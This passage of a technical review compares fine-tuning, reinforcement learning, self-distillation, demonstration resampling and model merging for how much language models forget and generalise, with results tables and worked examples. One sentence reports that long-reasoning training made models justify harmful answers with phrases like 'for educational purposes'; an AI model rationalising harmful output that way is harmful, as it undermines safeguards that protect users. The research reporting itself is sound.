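SFT made the models much worse under the new rules, which accounts for most of the gap. Reinforcement learning helped, but the model still solved only 15% of the card games. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also gave the model a checker's comments on each attempt and a chance to try again, so the experiment can't show whether the model's own text made the difference. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed the initial SFT, which stabilized the answer format.

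In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when trained with reinforcement learning and with SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for both methods and dozens of training settings. They then tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities, such as general knowledge and programming. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

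Forgetting depended closely on how far training had moved the model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

The classifier helps explain why the source of the text could matter. It had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Suppose that, when shown a 4, it gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" 5%, the other even digits 25% and the odd digits 20%. Reinforcement learning accepts every even answer, so the classifier can drop the odd ones and keep the rest in proportion. The new model's divergence from the old one is then −log 0.8, or 0.22. Demonstrations that always say "8" would make it just as accurate, but with a divergence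 of −log 0.05, or 3.00. (The paper's curve uses the divergence in the other direction.)

The team then worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that, at least in a small classifier, the SFT loss doesn't have to cause forgetting and the choice of demonstrations can prevent it.

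In a comparison by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from correct answers both kept the model closer to its starting point than training on fixed text did. The three researchers disagree with Lai and colleagues, who had attributed the reduced forgetting to learning from wrong answers.

### Fixed prompts and short training runs

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler reason for the failures in the card game. The training prompts always say that face cards count as 10, so a model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly during training. With a king, a queen and two 4s, the answer under the training rule is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4. If face cards count as 5, the answer is 5 × 5 − 4 ÷ 4, but a model that ignores the rule will still count them as 10.

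They tested this idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved none of the puzzles when the researchers told it to use numbers instead. When they kept that instruction but accepted only the old words, the model scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

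The team tried two changes to the demonstrations: varying the rules in the prompts and writing out the reasoning. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the card game:

| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Larger numbers | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
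| Reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Varying the rules got the model to read them, but it still failed when the cards had unfamiliar values. Written reasoning helped with both. Reinforcement learning still worked best with five cards.

The results show that a model can learn a general skill from another model's text. They are weaker evidence that demonstrations work better than reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a Qwen model that the team had already trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles.

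Training for too short a time can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but had improved little in some other subjects and was worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its scores on many of the tests outside mathematics fell, then rose above the base model's. Repetition helped even when the number of training steps was held fixed. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over about 20,000.

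The kind of solution mattered too:

| Training data | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning and solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
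| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Even training on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved the model's performance in programming and science, probably because the reasoning showed how to check a result and try another approach. Results were similar when DeepSeek-R1, from a different developer, wrote the mathematics solutions, so the benefit doesn't depend on text from the model's own family.

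Weaker base models gained little and mostly learned to write at length. Long reasoning also made models less safe, since they justified harmful answers with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

### Changing only whose text it is

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, came closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the text. They used distillation because a teacher model can give next-token probabilities for any text, whoever wrote it. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses and kept the rest of the training the same.

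They also varied how the loss compares the two models. If S is the student's distribution over next tokens and T the teacher's, the options are

forward KL = Σ T(v) × log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

where the sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. Forward KL penalises a student that misses what the teacher would write, and is the closer of the two to ordinary SFT. Reverse KL penalises a student that writes what the teacher wouldn't.

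Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The teacher gives each a probability of 50%, but the student gives one of them only 1%. The gradient on that token's logit is −0.49 with forward KL and about −0.05 with reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore does little to raise the probability of tokens the student rarely uses.

The team trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, running each combination of settings three times. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every case, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

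Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, scores on other tests changed by at most 1.3 points on average. At five times that rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who wrote the text. Many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning do not rule out the learning rate as an explanation. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning.

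The student's own text did help on harder problems. After training on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, students that had learned from their own text scored 10 to 15 points higher on puzzles with four numbers. This advantage didn't reliably last through further reinforcement learning, and the best final models came from students trained on the teacher's text.

Most of the responses in these experiments were short, averaging 94 to 135 tokens. On mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best score at the lower learning rate. This result fits the argument about compounding errors, but it comes from a single run.

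The study's conditions also favoured off-policy text. The teacher and student came from the same model family, so the teacher's wording may already have been likely for the student. The teacher also supplied probabilities for every token, far more information than a person gives by writing one response. Human demonstrations could well cause more forgetting than the teacher's text did.

### Which claims hold up

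The claim that "SFT memorizes" is too broad because it describes only models trained on bare answers to prompts that never change. Better demonstrations remove much of the memorization.

The link between forgetting and distance from the original model is better supported. It also helps explain the dispute over learning rates, because a high rate and unfamiliar text can both move a model far from the original. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close because the model rarely samples responses to which it assigns very low probability. SFT can also keep it close if the developer chooses the text carefully. A low learning rate may not be enough by itself, because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tried many settings for SFT and still found more forgetting than with reinforcement learning.

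A model plausibly learns to handle harder or longer tasks better from its own text, but the controlled evidence comes from very small models. If this is right, a developer whose only data is written demonstrations needs a way to turn them into on-policy training.

### Practising with the answer in view

Self-distillation does this by having one model play both teacher and student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use these steps:

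1. The student sees only the prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the prompt and the demonstration, with an instruction to give a response of its own.
3. At each position in the student's response, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and the demonstration says "Yes. Cool it within an hour, then freeze it in flat bags." The student writes "Yes, cooked rice freezes well. Let it cool", and could continue with "quickly" or "overnight". The student gives "quickly" a probability of 10% and "overnight" 40%. The teacher, which has read the demonstration, gives "quickly" 60% and "overnight" 5%.

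The method in effect scores each token by

log [p(token | prompt, demonstration, text so far) / p(token | prompt, text so far)]

This is 1.79 for "quickly" and −2.08 for "overnight". The demonstration serves as a kind of reward for the student's own words, and the student doesn't have to copy the writer's phrasing.

In the team's tests on chemistry, tool use and medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B learned more and forgot less this way than with SFT. When the team trained it on the three skills one after another, it kept the earlier ones, but with SFT it lost each skill as it started on the next.

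Self-distillation also helped when the demonstrations contained only short answers, without the writers' reasoning. Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, scored 31.2% on medical questions before training, 23.5% after SFT and 43.7% after self-distillation. SFT on these short answers taught the model to skip reasoning, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With self-distillation, the average fell only to 4,180.

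On tool use, the researchers also trained the student on fixed responses from the same teacher. This worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as full self-distillation. With the teacher held constant, training on the student's own text did help, though on only one task.

Self-distillation needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. It took about four times as long as SFT. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their prompts included no such text, so the team had to leave the first few tokens out of the loss. Most importantly for anyone writing demonstrations, the method struggled to produce large changes, such as turning an ordinary chat model into one that reasons at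 length.

### Putting the demonstration in the model's words

Another approach is to rewrite the demonstrations before training and then use ordinary SFT. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, aim for a response that keeps the expert's content but is as natural as possible for the model. In theory, the best distribution to draw from is

q(y) = p(y) / Z if y is equivalent to the expert's response, and 0 otherwise

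Here p is the original model and Z is the total probability it gives to equivalent responses. The even-digit classifier did this when it dropped the odd answers and kept the relative probabilities of the rest. If Z isn't too small, rejection sampling is enough. The new method is for problems where the model almost never finds an answer by itself.

The model first writes a draft with the expert's solution in its prompt. The program then repeatedly cuts the draft at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. Each time, it compares how likely the model would be to write the old and new drafts without the expert's solution, corrects for how easily the process could have produced each, and decides whether to keep the new one. A more likely draft usually replaces the old one, and a less likely draft sometimes does. The program builds longer responses in blocks.

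The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on tests of older abilities. The mathematics model was Qwen 2.5 3B, and the others were Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

| Training | Chemistry: new / old | Medicine: new / old | Mathematics: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% / 60.3% | 35.3% / 60.3% | 31.5% / 42.2% |
| SFT on expert responses | 61.8% / 52.0% | 44.8% / 35.3% | 24.3% / 38.9% |
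| SFT after one simple rewrite | 61.3% / 55.8% | 45.7% / 51.2% | Not reported |
| Self-distillation | 61.8% / 56.8% | 46.6% / 50.1% | 26.7% / 40.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Not reported | Not reported | 45.7% / 41.4% |
| SFT after repeated resampling | 66.0% / 58.6% | 45.8% / 51.6% | 49.5% / 42.0% |

(The paper gives 59.7% as the original 7B model's average on older abilities, but its five scores average 60.3%.)

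In mathematics, SFT on the dataset's solutions made the model worse, while SFT on solutions in the model's own words worked better than reinforcement learning. In medicine, however, one simple rewrite gave nearly all the benefit, and every method still lowered the model's scores on older abilities by about nine points or more.

Repeated resampling takes a lot of compute. By the paper's formula, a solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, would require the model to generate well over 100,000 tokens. Resampled text also doesn't transfer between models. Qwen did worse when trained on text resampled for Olmo than with any of the other methods. A developer who changes base models therefore has to resample the demonstrations, just as they would have to recheck which facts the model knows. For these reasons, it makes sense to try a simple rewrite first.

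### Keeping only part of the change

*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the demonstrations unchanged and limits SFT's effect on the model. Its simplest method, model merging, takes a weighted average of the parameters before and after training. If SFT moves a parameter from 2.0 to 2.4, an equally weighted average sets it to 2.2.

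A further method, which they call grafting, learns the change on an earlier version of the model, such as its base model, and adds part of it to the finished one:

θ_new = θ_finished + λ × (θ_early, trained − θ_early)

θ stands for the parameters, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change to keep. The idea is that training a finished model on something new disturbs the parameters behind its existing skills, while an earlier version puts more of the lesson elsewhere. Optionally, the method also leaves out changes to the parameters that matter most for old tasks.

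The team tested Qwen 3 models on hard mathematics problems that the models rarely or never solved in 16 attempts, using solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without merging, neither SFT nor self-distillation improved on the original 1.7-billion-parameter model. With merging, self-distillation lost its advantage over SFT, and grafting beat both on new and old problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, both grafting and merged SFT beat self-distillation. Grafting was also about ten times as fast per training step, because the model didn't have to write responses during training.

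In another experiment, the team used rejection sampling to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. The model generally did worse on the hard problems than when trained on the teacher's solutions, but its scores on older tests were similar.

The researchers also taught the smaller model 1,125 facts about an invented world. Grafting taught it nearly all of them with little or no loss of mathematical ability. Self-distillation preserved its mathematical ability but taught it fewer facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had found the opposite with facts about natural disasters in 2025. Their model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. It had 7 billion parameters, and their results suggest that smaller models make poor teachers. But the 8-billion-parameter result in mathematics shows that model size doesn't fully explain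 the difference.

Grafting requires an earlier version of the model, and the team had to try many values of λ. Ordinary merging needs only the model from before SFT, which every developer has. It takes little enough compute to try before any kind of on-policy training.

### When to write like the model

If a model's draft is mostly good, a writer should usually correct it and leave the rest alone. Suppose the draft on freezing rice is:

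> Yes, cooked rice freezes well. Let it cool overnight on the counter, then put it in an airtight container.

The fault is the cooling time, because rice left out overnight can cause food poisoning. A light edit would be:

> Yes, cooked rice freezes well. Let it cool quickly, ideally within an hour, then put it in an airtight container.

When a writer corrects a response the model wrote, most of the remaining words are ones the model would have chosen anyway, so the correction accounts for most of the loss. A complete rewrite in the writer's own style would teach the same correction along with many changes nobody asked for.

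A developer can find such changes by having the model compute the probability of each word in a demonstration and showing the writer the least likely ones. If "hour" is among them, it should stay because it makes the correction, but the writer should probably replace "forthwith".

Some demonstrations are meant to teach the model to respond differently, and rewriting them in its own words could remove that difference. If the developer wants shorter answers, for example, the demonstration should be "Yes. Cool it within an hour, then freeze it", even though the model would have written three sentences. The same applies when the developer wants a new tone, a different way of reasoning, or creative work without the model's usual phrasing.

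Writers can also help with compounding errors by starting from a mistake the model has actually made. In the card game, the model's attempt and the writer's continuation might be:

> **Model:** 10 + 10 = 20. 20 + 4 = 24.
>
> **Writer:** That leaves a 4 unused, so it doesn't count. You could multiply the tens instead. 10 × 10 = 100, 100 − 4 = 96, and 96 ÷ 4 = 24.

The developer should mask the model's part in training, so that SFT teaches only the recovery.
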